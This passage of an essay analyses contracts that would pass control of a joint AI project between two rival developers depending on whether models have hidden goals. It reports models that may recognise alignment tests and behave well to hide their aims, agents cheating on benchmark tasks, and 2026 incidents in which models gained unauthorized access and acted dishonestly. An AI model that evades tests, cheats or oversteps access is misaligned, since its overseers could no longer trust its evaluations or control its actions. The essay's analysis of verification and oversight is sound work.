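| Alice and Bob bet a cake on its color | 27 each | 20 each | None |
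| Ann and Bill bet on oil | $1.33 each | $1 each | None |
| Barry funds Agnes's company | $4.5 million for Agnes, $0.8 million for Barry | Nothing | Success above about 17% |

Gilboa and colleagues proved that parties who share the same credence can't all want a pure bet. Suppose each party starts with a guaranteed amount, no party enjoys risk for its own sake, and the bet only redistributes existing resources. Each party would want the bet only if it expected to end up with more than its guaranteed amount. If they all expected this at the same credence, their expected amounts would add up to more than the total, which is impossible.

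They also showed that when people accept a trade that fails the test, an outsider can design a bet that those people would all take and that earns the outsider a guaranteed profit. Suppose a broker offers to arrange A and B's bet in return for 5 percent of the control, whether F is true or false. Each developer would still expect 0.76, so both would accept. They would even accept a fee of 37 percent. A and B would then have less control between them in both states, in exchange for only the chance to bet.

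Many real deals would combine a bet with other sources of gain. Suppose control is worth 3 to each developer in its favored state and 1 in the other, and their credences in F are again 80 and 20 percent. Each expects 2.4 from the full swap and 1.3 from an even split. The deal passes because both would also gain at a shared credence of 50 percent. But each would gain 0.5 at that credence, less than half the 1.1 it expects by its own beliefs. A deal can therefore pass even if the parties greatly overestimate how much it will help them.

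The test also counts beliefs that neither party finds plausible. In another of Gilboa and colleagues' examples, Abigail is certain of one state and Bart of another. Their joint investment passes because both would profit in a third state that each considers impossible. Someone drafting a bet between A and B might make it pass by adding a far-fetched state in which both do extremely well. A stricter version would accept only beliefs that lie between those of the parties.

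But Gilboa and Samuelson argued in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the original test might be too narrow for people who don't reason from a single set of probabilities. Some AI developers may be in this position about F, with no basis for choosing a credence of 20 percent over one of 40 percent.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin had described the problem in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), a paper first presented in 1997. He used the term spurious unanimity for cases where people agree on a choice but not on the reasons for it. In one example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its richer neighbor. Some want it because they expect it to end the country's traditional way of life. The others love that way of life and expect the bridge to add a little convenience without disturbing it. An international organization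 will pay for the bridge if the people agree, but Mongin thought the organization shouldn't base its decision on this kind of agreement.

A and B's bet has the same structure. They disagree about whether F is true and about who should be in control, and these disagreements offset each other so that both want the bet. If A adopted B's credence in F, it would reject the deal. Mongin thought that such an agreement gives an outsider no reason to endorse a choice, but also no reason to oppose it. If a government had to approve the bet, the companies' agreement would therefore be a weak argument in its favor.

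Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) took a similar view of two people who agree to fight a duel. They thought society should have to follow a unanimous preference only where people's beliefs agree, though they didn't argue that the duel shouldn't take place. Their weaker requirement lets society average people's utilities and probabilities separately. A jointly owned machine that worked this way would be very different from Critch's. If it gave A and B equal weight, it would treat F as 50 percent likely and have no reason to prefer the bet to an even split.

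### Why the disagreement should shrink

A and B may not disagree for long if they take each other seriously. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same priors (credences before seeing the evidence) and their posteriors (credences afterward) for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. Suppose A and B both started with 50 percent credence in F. A's tests then favored F by 4 to 1, and B's independent tests favored not-F by 4 to 1. Once they compare credences, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was, so both return to 50 percent and the bet is worth no more to them than an even split.

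Comparing opinions might also lead A and B to a credence outside the range of their original ones. Mongin described two people who each draw a ball from an urn in private and put it back. Suppose a tenth of the balls are white and both people draw a white one. Asked how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them, each says 10 percent, since the other would have to have drawn a white ball too. When they hear each other's answers, each realizes that the other did, and both become certain that the number is even.

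Milgrom and Stokey reached a related conclusion in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982). Suppose risk-averse traders have already made every exchange that would benefit them all, and each then receives private information. They can't agree on a new trade if it is common knowledge that everyone expects to benefit, because each trader's willingness to trade is evidence of that trader's private information. Similarly, if B offers to give up all control if F is true, A should consider that B may have private evidence against F.

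Milgrom and Stokey's result applies only when the parties have nothing left to gain except by profiting from their information. It doesn't rule out a deal based on different priorities or on insurance against losing a race. Developers about to start a dangerous race have a lot to gain from avoiding it, so the result doesn't apply to them.

Aumann's theorem also has demanding conditions. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) lists several that his proof uses but his theorem omits. For instance, the two people must have common knowledge that they share a prior and that each updates on evidence in the standard way. B may suspect that A's researchers find hidden goals because they are looking for them, while A may suspect that B's sales targets affect its judgment. Each could then know the other's credence but give it little weight.

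A and B may also have started with different priors. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler accepted that reasonable people can do so when there is no agreed method for calculating a probability. Everyone can calculate the chance that a fair coin lands heads at least once in three tosses, but not the chance that a war will break out in the Middle East in the coming year. F is more like the war, because there is no long record of similar systems from which to calculate how often hidden goals occur. Different priors can explain why A and B would knowingly bet, but they don't make the bet good for both, since there is still no shared credence at which both gain.

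### Betting as the price of cooperation

A stronger defense of the bet is that the developers might refuse to cooperate without it. Critch and Russell hoped that letting owners settle bets through shared AI systems would make those systems more attractive and give powerful groups less reason to race. Suppose a race has a 20 percent chance of ending in a disaster that leaves A and B with nothing, and each believes it has a 75 percent chance of winning full control if there is no disaster. Each then expects 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 from racing, so both turn down an even split. No other fixed division would work, because each demands more than 0.6 and there is only 1 unit to divide. But each values the bet on F at 0.8, so both would sign it.

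Compared with the race, this bet passes Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler's test. If both developers thought F was 50 percent likely and that each was equally likely to win the race, the bet would be worth 0.5 to each and the race 0.4. The race was already a bet between two overconfident sides, and it also risked destroying what they were betting on. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives a similar example of spurious unanimity, in which two sides agree to go to war because each is confident.

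A and B wouldn't have to bet all of the control. If each got 70 percent of it in its favored state and 30 percent in the other, each would expect 0.62, which is more than it expects from racing. But they need to keep disagreeing about F until they sign. If further discussion brought both to 50 percent on F but left each just as confident of winning the race, each would expect only 0.5 from the bet, and they would race. If they also came to see the race as even, each would expect only 0.4 from racing, and an even split of control would be enough to avoid it.

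## Proving which state of the world has come about

A and B's contingent deal works only if an outsider can tell whether F, the claim about hidden goals, is true. Even if both companies know that F is true, B can keep control by telling an arbitrator that it is false. The arbitrator would hear the same two claims if F were false, because A would still say it was true. Unless some evidence differs between the two states, the arbitrator has to rule the same way in both, and the contingent deal becomes a fixed division of control. An even split would then be worth 1 to each developer, instead of the 1.5 they expected from the deal.

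### Paying for an audit only when it matters

Good evidence is usually expensive. In 1979 the economist Robert Townsend worked out how a contract can reduce spending on it, and his theory is known as costly state verification. One party privately learns how a venture has turned out, and the other can find out only by paying for an audit. Under Townsend's contract, the second party pays for an audit only when the first party's report would change what somebody owes.

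Suppose a borrower owes $100. If the borrower pays in full, the lender has no reason to check the books. If the borrower reports that the business earned only $60, too little to repay the debt, the lender should check. Every report the lender doesn't audit must lead to the same payment, or the borrower would always make the unaudited report with the lowest payment. This helps explain why ordinary loans require a fixed payment and lenders audit only after a default.

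Suppose B runs the joint project and reports on F. A can accept a report that F is true without an audit, because that report hands control to A and B has no motive to make it falsely. If B reports that F is false, it keeps control, so A needs to audit that report. When F is 50 percent likely to be true and B is honest, the developers need an audit only half the time.

Townsend found that random audits can be cheaper still. If F is true and B lies, B keeps control, which it values at 1, unless an audit exposes the lie. Suppose that B, if caught, loses control and pays a penalty worth P. Lying stops being worthwhile once the chance of an audit reaches 1 / (1 + P), which is 50 percent for a penalty of 1 and 25 percent for a penalty of 3. The penalty has to be something B can't withhold, such as money that a third party already holds.

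In Townsend's model, an audit always uncovers the truth. Nobody can yet perform an audit like that for F.

### When the test is unreliable

Suppose A and B let a test decide. If F is true, the test detects it 70 percent of the time. If F is false, the test raises a false alarm 10 percent of the time. A gets full control after a positive result, and B gets it after a negative one. As before, both have a credence of 50 percent in F, and control is worth 3 to each developer in its favored state and 1 in the other. A's expected value is

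½ × 0.7 × 3 + ½ × 0.1 × 1 = 1.10,

and B's is

½ × 0.3 × 1 + ½ × 0.9 × 3 = 1.50.

Both still do better than under an even split, but A loses most of its gain because it goes without control whenever the test misses F. B expects as much as it would from a perfect test, because it loses 0.15 from false alarms and gains 0.15 from the cases the test misses.

If the detection rate falls to 60 percent, A expects 0.95 and refuses the deal. A breaks even at about 63 percent. B could still save the deal by giving A a larger share. For instance, if A kept 10 percent of the control after a negative result, A would expect 1.055 and B 1.395.

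The table shows what happens to the full swap as the test becomes less reliable. It also shows how much each developer would expect to gain if A kept enough control after a negative result to make their expected gains equal.

| Detection rate | False alarms | A expects from full swap | B expects from full swap | Share A keeps after a negative result for equal gains | Each then expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
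| 100% | 0% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0% | 1.50 |
| 70% | 10% | 1.10 | 1.50 | 17% | 1.25 |
| 60% | 10% | 0.95 | 1.55 | 23% | 1.19 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.35 | 1.75 | 41% | 1.03 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.20 | 1.80 | 44% | 1.00 |

What each party receives under a contract depends on the evidence, so weak evidence can remove the gain even when both parties are honest and value control very differently. In the last row, a positive result is equally likely whether or not F is true, so no adjustment of the shares can make both developers better off than an even split.

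Another test helps if its mistakes are independent of the original test's. Suppose two such tests each detect F 70 percent of the time and raise false alarms 10 percent of the time, and A gets control if at least one is positive. Together they detect F 91 percent of the time and raise false alarms 19 percent of the time. With the shares adjusted for equal gains, each developer expects about 1.33, up from 1.25. But if a model that can fool one test can also fool the other, the extra test adds nothing.

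### Dates, revenue and benchmarks

A calendar date is the easiest trigger to prove, but it has no connection with F, so in practice it belongs in the last row of the table. It is more useful as a backstop. For example, A and B could agree to divide control evenly if nobody has reached a finding by the end of 2029.

Revenue is almost as easy to prove, since accountants already audit it, but a company near the threshold could change the figure by bringing sales forward, delaying them or booking them through an affiliate. The bigger drawback is that customers may pay just as much for a model with hidden goals as for one without, at least until something goes wrong.

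Capability benchmarks have more to do with safety, because hidden goals are more dangerous in a more capable model. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, publishes a well-known measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. One of the main researchers behind the measure warned that many people overstate its precision (METR, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that the speed at which horizons double changes by less than 10 percent under different assumptions. The horizons themselves are much less certain, because a systematic error in the human completion times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

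If a contract set its threshold at 40 hours, a model that scored exactly 40 might have a true time horizon as low as 17 hours or as high as 92, a factor of 2.3 either way. METR's researcher reported that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months. At that pace, a factor of 2.3 equals about four months of progress, so A and B could accept the same trend and still disagree by several months about when a model reached the threshold.

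Other problems affect what the scores mean. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that 64 of the tasks in the collection behind the benchmark, about 34 percent, have public solutions, which models have almost certainly seen in training. It is unclear how many of those 64 are among the 97 tasks that METR used. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes METR's finding that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, often in elaborate ways. A benchmark also stops being informative once models solve nearly all of it. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), this has happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research. Even a perfect measure of what a model can do would not establish F, which is about what the model wants.

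### Alignment evaluations and who runs them

Alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, address F most directly. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful models might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may have taught their models only to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra also found the companies' safety claims too imprecise to verify or disprove.

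A model may also recognize that it is being tested. This is worse than ordinary measurement error, because a model with hidden goals has a reason to behave well during a test. Such behavior would lower the detection rate without reducing false alarms, so A would bear the loss. METR (2026) raised this problem in its March review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, given that the model might recognize the tests.

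The developers may be tempted to distort the results. Suppose B runs the test and lowers the detection rate from 70 to 60 percent, perhaps by training the model on similar questions. Under the full swap, B's expected value rises from 1.50 to 1.55, and A's falls from 1.10 to 0.95. If A ran the test, raising the false alarm rate from 10 to 20 percent would add 0.05 to A's expected value and subtract 0.15 from B's. Either developer could skew the results without faking anything, because there are many defensible ways to choose a model version, write the prompts and decide when to stop looking.

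### Incidents

Several incidents in 2026 show how hard it would be for A and B to agree on what models' real-world behavior proves, even if they preferred to rely on that kind of evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 had internet access by design and took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

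Anthropic has described the causes of the incidents in different ways. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes a critic's complaint that the company told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later retreated from that explanation. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes them to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Outsiders disagree too. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, observe that the AI safety community largely treated that year's incidents as a crisis for alignment, and present their own view as a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity experts.

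None of this settles F. In the four misconfigured tests, the models recklessly pursued the task they had been given, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. A trigger that covered any unauthorized access would therefore have given A control without evidence of a hidden goal. If the contract required an incident caused by a hidden goal, someone would have to prove the model's motive. The UK case looks somewhat closer to F, since Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

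The developer also holds most of the records. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While gathering material for METR in August, it noticed transcripts that the search had missed, containing a fourth incident from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Anthropic did this voluntarily, but a company that would lose control of its best system if it found one more incident would have a strong reason to search less thoroughly. A contract would also need a rule for evidence that is found after control has changed hands.

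### What outside experts can establish today

Recent reviews of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) are a good test of how far outside experts could settle F. In the report, published in August, Anthropic claimed that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely in the models covered, which is close to the opposite of F. It supported this claim with four arguments. Its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment each suggested that such misalignment was unlikely. Its experience with deliberately adversarial training and its training of these particular models each suggested only that it was "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic also acknowledged that models might recognize tests more often than it believed, or be better at acting covertly.

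Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed.

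If A and B had asked these reviewers to decide F, control would have depended on the burden of proof, going to A if B had to rule out hidden goals and to B if A had to prove them. The developers also couldn't simply replace F with the question of whether the risk is low. A model that can't do much harm may still have hidden goals, and reassurance based on its limited capabilities will no longer hold as models improve.

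Better access doesn't necessarily produce a clear answer. In November, after seeing extensive non-public data, METR published reviews of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two parties can therefore agree about the danger and still disagree about whether an agreement's trigger condition has been met.

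Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic called a speedup above 2 plausible, and that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. If control of a project depended on reaching 2, a difference of 1.5 percent would decide who got it. A sliding scale would make small errors less important, but the developers would again have to share control. For example, A's share could rise steadily from zero at a speedup of 1.5 to 100 percent at 2.5, so that 1.97 would give A 47 percent and 2.03 would give it 53 percent.

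METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows why rivals may struggle to examine such evidence together. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. In a deal between A and B, each party would be one of those other developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about how to combine it.

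### Who should decide

A court can order both companies to produce documents and can make their engineers testify under oath. But a serious technical dispute can take years, and judges without relevant training may have to choose between the experts each side has hired. Civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not. In the example with 70 percent detection, someone who starts out 50 percent confident of F should be 87.5 percent confident after a positive result, which meets that standard. If the contract demanded 90 percent certainty, A could never gain control through the test and would have no reason to sign.

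A panel of experts, like the one Microsoft and OpenAI chose to verify a declaration of AGI, would need less explanation of the technology. A and B might each appoint one member and let those two choose a third, who would often have the deciding vote. The developers may therefore fight over the third appointment as hard as they would over F. A panel formed after a dispute begins would also depend heavily on what the developers choose to show it.

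An auditor who works with both companies from the start would know where to look for evidence. Rivals have already accepted something similar for a short period. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which gave METR access to internal models and non-public information.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed embedding evaluators such as METR inside AI companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that METR isn't a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, isn't independent enough and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its shared research center also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that under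 the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest.

A contract between rivals could solve the problem of authority by requiring both companies' consent to dismiss the auditor. It couldn't so easily increase the number of qualified people without ties to the industry. Secrecy is another difficulty. The auditor could give A and B a verdict while keeping the evidence confidential, but the loser would then have to give up control based on evidence it had never seen. Cotra favors publishing as much of the evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can judge the evaluators too.

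Forethought proposes AI arbiters as a way to avoid personal ties altogether. The parties would agree in advance on the model, the question, the date for asking it, and tests of whether the model reasons fairly, openly and rigorously. The model, perhaps a future one from a developer they both roughly trust, could then rule for either side or void the deal. Forethought thinks a model's biases may be easier to audit than a person's, and that a model could build a reputation by answering many similar questions.

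Letting an arbiter void the deal would be useful where the evidence is unclear. Suppose an arbiter is always right when it rules, but voids the deal half the time in each state, in which case A and B divide control evenly. Each would expect ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 1 = 1.25, the same as from the test with 70 percent detection and equal gains. A cautious arbiter can therefore still be worth having, as long as the developers do split control evenly after a voided deal and don't return to racing.

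Forethought acknowledges that the parties would have to negotiate which model and prompt to use. This would be particularly difficult for A and B, because each might suspect the other of having trained its models to favor their maker. A model from a third company would avoid that suspicion but might still have hidden goals, and passing a fairness test would be weak reassurance, since the model might recognize the test. An older, less capable model might be safer but unable to follow the evidence.

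Anthropic's *Risk Report* already includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment in Claude models. This may catch mistakes in the argument, but A would be unwise to give up control based on such a review. A and B could instead accept a model's finding that F is true but send a finding that F is false to human experts, because a model with something to hide would be more likely to report that F is false. Townsend's lender similarly treats the borrower's reports differently depending on what they say.

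## Terms that cannot cover every future

An arbiter may know exactly what happened and still have no terms to apply. For example, A and B's deal doesn't settle who gets control if F, the claim about hidden goals, is true of one training method but false of another.

Some gaps arise because nobody thought of a possibility. *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, O'Keefe's report on agreements meant to outlast the arrival of advanced AI, describes a customer with a long-term rental of neon signs. War broke out, the authorities restricted lighting at night, and the signs became useless. Parties may also foresee something without being able to describe it. A and B might both expect somebody to invent a better test for hidden goals, but they can't specify the test in a contract without inventing it first.

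Writing terms for every possibility would also be impractical. Ten unsettled yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and 20 have more than a million. Drafting all those terms would add legal fees and delay, and O'Keefe points out that some clauses cause offense. A may not want to open negotiations by proposing terms for the case where B cheats. Even detailed terms can leave gaps if nobody knows how a court will read them. In an example O'Keefe takes from the law professor Richard Craswell, the ideal contract would excuse a seller whose costs rise by more than 127 percent, but a court may be unable to measure those costs accurately enough to apply that rule.

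O'Keefe distinguishes three problems that are especially serious for agreements about advanced AI. Uncertainty means knowing the possible outcomes but not which one will happen, as with a coin toss. A and B's original deal handles this well, since it has terms for F being true and for F being false. Indeterminacy means not knowing what the possible outcomes are, as when someone rolls a die without knowing how many sides it has. F could turn out half true in several ways that the developers haven't listed. Unfamiliarity means knowing what will happen but not what it will be like, as when you know you will be in Uzbekistan next year but have never been there. A and B might agree that a new kind of system will replace their joint project by 2029, perhaps a large population of models that continually retrain one another, and still have little idea what controlling it would involve. A clause giving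 A every vote on the release of new models would be useless if the system kept changing and nobody ever released anything.

A gap in the agreement matters more when one side can fill it alone. Suppose the developers see a 20 percent chance that F turns out half true, a 40 percent chance that it is fully true, and a 40 percent chance that it is fully false. As before, full control is worth 3 to each developer in its favored state and 1 in the other, and it is worth 2 to each if F is half true. If they split control evenly when F is half true, each expects 0.4 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.4, slightly less than the 1.5 they expected when they ignored the gap. If B is running the project and keeps control in that case, B expects 1.6 and A expects 1.2. If the chance of a half-true result were above one third, A would do better with an even split from the start and would refuse to sign.

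### Who decides what the contract leaves open

Before 1986, economists mostly studied contracts that covered everything that could happen, as Oliver Hart recalls in *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017). That year, he and Sanford Grossman built a theory around the question of who has the right to decide what a contract leaves out. They called this the residual control right and argued that owning an asset means having this right over it.

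Hart's example is a power plant built next to a coal mine. The two companies sign a long contract for coal, but they can't list every possible impurity. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the problem. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract allows the mine to supply it. The plant can pay the mine to switch to low-ash coal, but the mine can charge a high price because bringing coal from elsewhere would cost so much. Economists call this hold-up. A plant owner who expects it may build halfway between several mines, despite higher transport costs, or buy the mine before building.

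A could face a similar problem. Suppose A could spend $60 million on a repair tool that works only on the joint system and would be worth $100 million to whoever runs the system. If B has the residual control right, A needs B's permission to use the tool. A might expect to split the $100 million evenly with B, which would give A $50 million, less than the tool costs, so A wouldn't build it. If A has the residual control right, it can use the tool without B's permission and keep the full gain. But B then has the same worry about anything it might build for the system, such as software for serving millions of customers. The right should go to the developer whose investment matters more to the project.

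Hart also argues that assets should have the same owner if they work only together. If A owned the model and B owned the only computing cluster that could run it, each could demand better terms by threatening to withhold its asset. He adds that ownership gives less bargaining power when the people who run an asset are irreplaceable. A could own every chip and every copy of the model and still have to bargain with B's engineers if nobody else understood the system.

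### Passing control on a signal

In Grossman and Hart's theory, one party has the residual control right whatever happens. In *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (1992), Aghion and Bolton studied when that right should change hands. Their model has an entrepreneur with an idea but no money, and a wealthy investor who cares only about financial returns. The entrepreneur also values things she can't pass on to the investor, such as the satisfaction of pursuing her own vision.

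In Vauhkonen (2003), *Financial contracts and contingent control rights*, an entrepreneur and an investor sign a contract, and the investor pays for the project. Both then observe the state of the world but can't prove it to a court. A public signal, such as short-term profit, gives imperfect evidence of the state. The two may renegotiate, and then whoever has control chooses what the company does. That choice is too complex to specify in the contract, but the contract can make control depend on the signal.

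Two of the three states in Vauhkonen's numerical example suffice to show how this works. In the good state, pursuing the entrepreneur's vision earns 100 and gives her private benefits worth 150, while maximizing profit earns 200 and gives her no private benefits. In the bad state, pursuing her vision earns nothing and gives her benefits worth 30, while maximizing profit earns 60. The total of earnings and private benefits is therefore highest when her vision is pursued in the good state and profit is maximized in the bad one. Suppose the states are equally likely, the signal is accurate, the investor initially has a right to all the earnings, and the entrepreneur sets the terms of any renegotiation.

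| Who has control | Investor expects | Total value, including private benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Entrepreneur always | 50 | 155 |
| Entrepreneur in the good state, investor in the bad state | 80 | 155 |
| Investor always | 130 | 130 |

If the entrepreneur always has control, she offers to maximize profit in the bad state in return for the whole 60. The company makes the best choice, but the investor gets nothing in that state. If the investor always has control, the company maximizes profit even in the good state. The entrepreneur would pay to change this but has no money. For a project that costs 70, only contingent control, of the three arrangements, both repays the investor and leads to the best choice in each state.

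B, which wants to go ahead, resembles the entrepreneur, and A, which might contribute computing power, resembles the investor. If B always had control, A could try to buy it whenever F was true. But if B could set the price, it would take A's whole gain, so A would expect no gain from the deal and refuse to sign. Under the contingent deal, A gets control when F is true without buying it.

However, the model depends on the entrepreneur being poor, and AI developers can often pay each other large sums. If money could settle every disagreement, A and B could put one developer in charge permanently and let the other buy particular decisions, with an upfront payment to make the deal fair. The contingent deal is most useful when control is worth more than a rival could pay, or when a developer wouldn't sell it at any price. Either may well be true of control over a system that could overrule all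 rivals.

The case for transferring control also depends on the fact that neither party would choose well in both states. Goldstein explains in *Financial Contracting* that if one party's own interests lead it to the best action in every state, that party can keep control. If A would deploy the models as widely as B once it knew that F was false, there would be no need to transfer control to B.

An earlier comment, also titled *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting* (Vauhkonen, 2002), showed that Aghion and Bolton's main result needs an extra condition. The 2003 paper explains that Aghion and Bolton had overlooked some contracts in which the investor keeps control. In the example above, the contract could give the entrepreneur half of the earnings after a good signal. The investor would then get 100 if the company maximized profit. The entrepreneur could offer to give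 up her half in return for being allowed to pursue her vision, which would also earn the investor 100. The investor would again expect 80 overall, and the company would again make the best choices. Similarly, A could stay in charge and B could be given a share of revenue if F was false. B could then give up that share in return for permission to deploy, but only if A was willing to sell that permission.

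Vauhkonen also added a middle state, which fits the case where F is half true. After a middling signal, the two parties must agree on what to do, and if they can't, each has a 50 percent chance of taking control. In the example, a compromise gives the investor 60 and the entrepreneur 50, while the coin toss is worth 45 to each, so they compromise. A and B could compromise by deploying the models trained by the safe method and repairing the others. If this was worth 1.4 to each and the coin toss only 1, they would agree to avoid the toss. A simple veto could work less well, because a developer that didn't mind delay could block everything until it got its way.

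Contingent control may also improve the developers' behavior. In Yerramilli's (2011) model, either managers keep control only after good results or investors have it throughout, because letting managers stay in charge after poor results would weaken their incentives. If B could reduce the chance of hidden goals by training its models more carefully, the prospect of losing control would give it a reason to do so. A would have the opposite incentive, since it gains control if the models turn out badly. In Dessein's *Information and Control in Ventures and Alliances*, an entrepreneur gives up control to show that her goals are close to the investor's. B's willingness to hand over control if F is true might likewise be evidence that B takes hidden goals seriously, though it might only show that B considers F very unlikely.

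### How venture capitalists do it

Investors in start-ups have written contracts like this for decades. Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) collected the contracts for 213 investments that 14 venture capital firms made in 119 companies between 1986 and 1999. Voting control could change hands depending on the company's later performance or other events in 18 percent of the financings, and in 25 percent of companies' first rounds. In 18 percent, the investors would gain control of the board if things went badly. In 73 percent, some right or payment depended on a later event.

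The triggers were often specific. One contract gave the investors voting control if earnings before interest and taxes fell below a set amount. Another gave them three more board seats if the company's net worth fell too low, and a third gave them a majority of the board if the company failed to recruit a chief executive within nine months. Investors could also lose control. In about 95 percent of the financings, their special shares would convert into ordinary ones if the company went public on good enough terms, typically at three or more times the price they had paid.

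Hart considers Kaplan and Stromberg's study significant support for Aghion and Bolton, noting that control moves because a certain state of the world occurs, not because the company has missed a payment. The study's detailed breakdown is less clear on this. Board control depended on a missed dividend or a failure to buy back shares in 19 percent of financings, but on financial performance in only 0.5 percent. It never depended on a nonfinancial result such as a drug approval or a working product. Investors used such results mainly to decide when founders received shares, which could carry votes, and when to release more money. A and B would make all of the control depend on a technical finding, for which the study offers much less precedent.

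The sample is also limited, because Kaplan and Stromberg got the contracts from firms they already had relationships with and had data on only 59 percent of the companies' financing rounds. They think the firms were probably better than average. They studied the contracts' terms, not how often control changed hands or whether anyone resisted. Investors and founders also wanted the same company to succeed, whereas A and B are rivals.

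Pereira (2023) argues in *The Law of Contingent Control in Venture Capital* that settling transfers of control in advance avoids the cost and possible failure of later negotiations. Pereira prefers building the transfer into the company's shares to putting it in a separate agreement among shareholders. Parts of such agreements may be unenforceable, and a shareholder who breaks one may only have to pay damages. A and B could therefore set up a joint company with classes of shares whose voting rights change after a finding on F.

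### Whether the parties need to describe the future

The theory of incomplete contracts awkwardly assumes that the power plant's owner can't describe the problem with the coal but can predict how much hold-up will cost. *Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 1999) presents an argument Tirole developed with Eric Maskin that people who can predict their gains and losses that well may not need to describe the future in advance. They can agree on payments now and leave the descriptions until later.

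A's repair tool costs $60 million to build and would be worth $100 million to B if B were running the project. Neither can describe the tool before A invents it. They could still sign a contract under which A describes a tool later and B either accepts it for $70 million or refuses it and pays nothing. The contract would also forbid any other deal between them. B would accept a useful tool, because it is worth more than the price, and refuse a useless one. A would expect a profit of $10 million, so it would build the tool.

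The ban on other deals is hard to maintain. If B refused a useful tool, both sides would gain from renegotiating, and an even split would give A only $50 million. B would therefore refuse the tool on purpose, and A would expect this and not build it. A court can't prevent this, because B acts just as it would if the tool were useless. In Tirole's version of the example, no contract can give the inventor more than half of the invention's value once the parties can renegotiate.

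In 1999, Ilya Segal, and separately Hart and John Moore, defended incomplete contracts by combining renegotiation with complexity. They considered investments that mainly benefit the party making them, in cases where any of many goods might turn out to be the right one to trade. Even the best contract then does little better than none. Tirole notes that complexity isn't needed when an investment mainly benefits the other party. For such investments, Yeon-Koo Che and Donald Hausch had found conditions under which renegotiation alone makes the best contract no better than none. A's tool is an investment that mainly benefits B whenever B is running the project.

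It is much more realistic to assume that AI developers can renegotiate an agreement than to assume that they can forbid renegotiation. O'Keefe notes that the law usually protects people's right to change a contract by mutual consent, and usually doesn't let them waive that right. Two companies would also find it hard to leave a very valuable system idle because they had promised to make no further deals.

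But both sides of this debate assume that the parties can predict what each outcome would be worth to them. A and B may be able to predict the value of next year's computing power or revenue, but they can hardly do so for a kind of system that nobody has built. Their contract may therefore have even larger gaps than Hart, Moore and Segal's models imply.

### Five legal tools

O'Keefe's general advice is to agree now on how to make some decisions later, when the parties know more. They must still set limits on those decisions, because a court won't enforce an agreement that is too vague. O'Keefe examines five ways of doing this.

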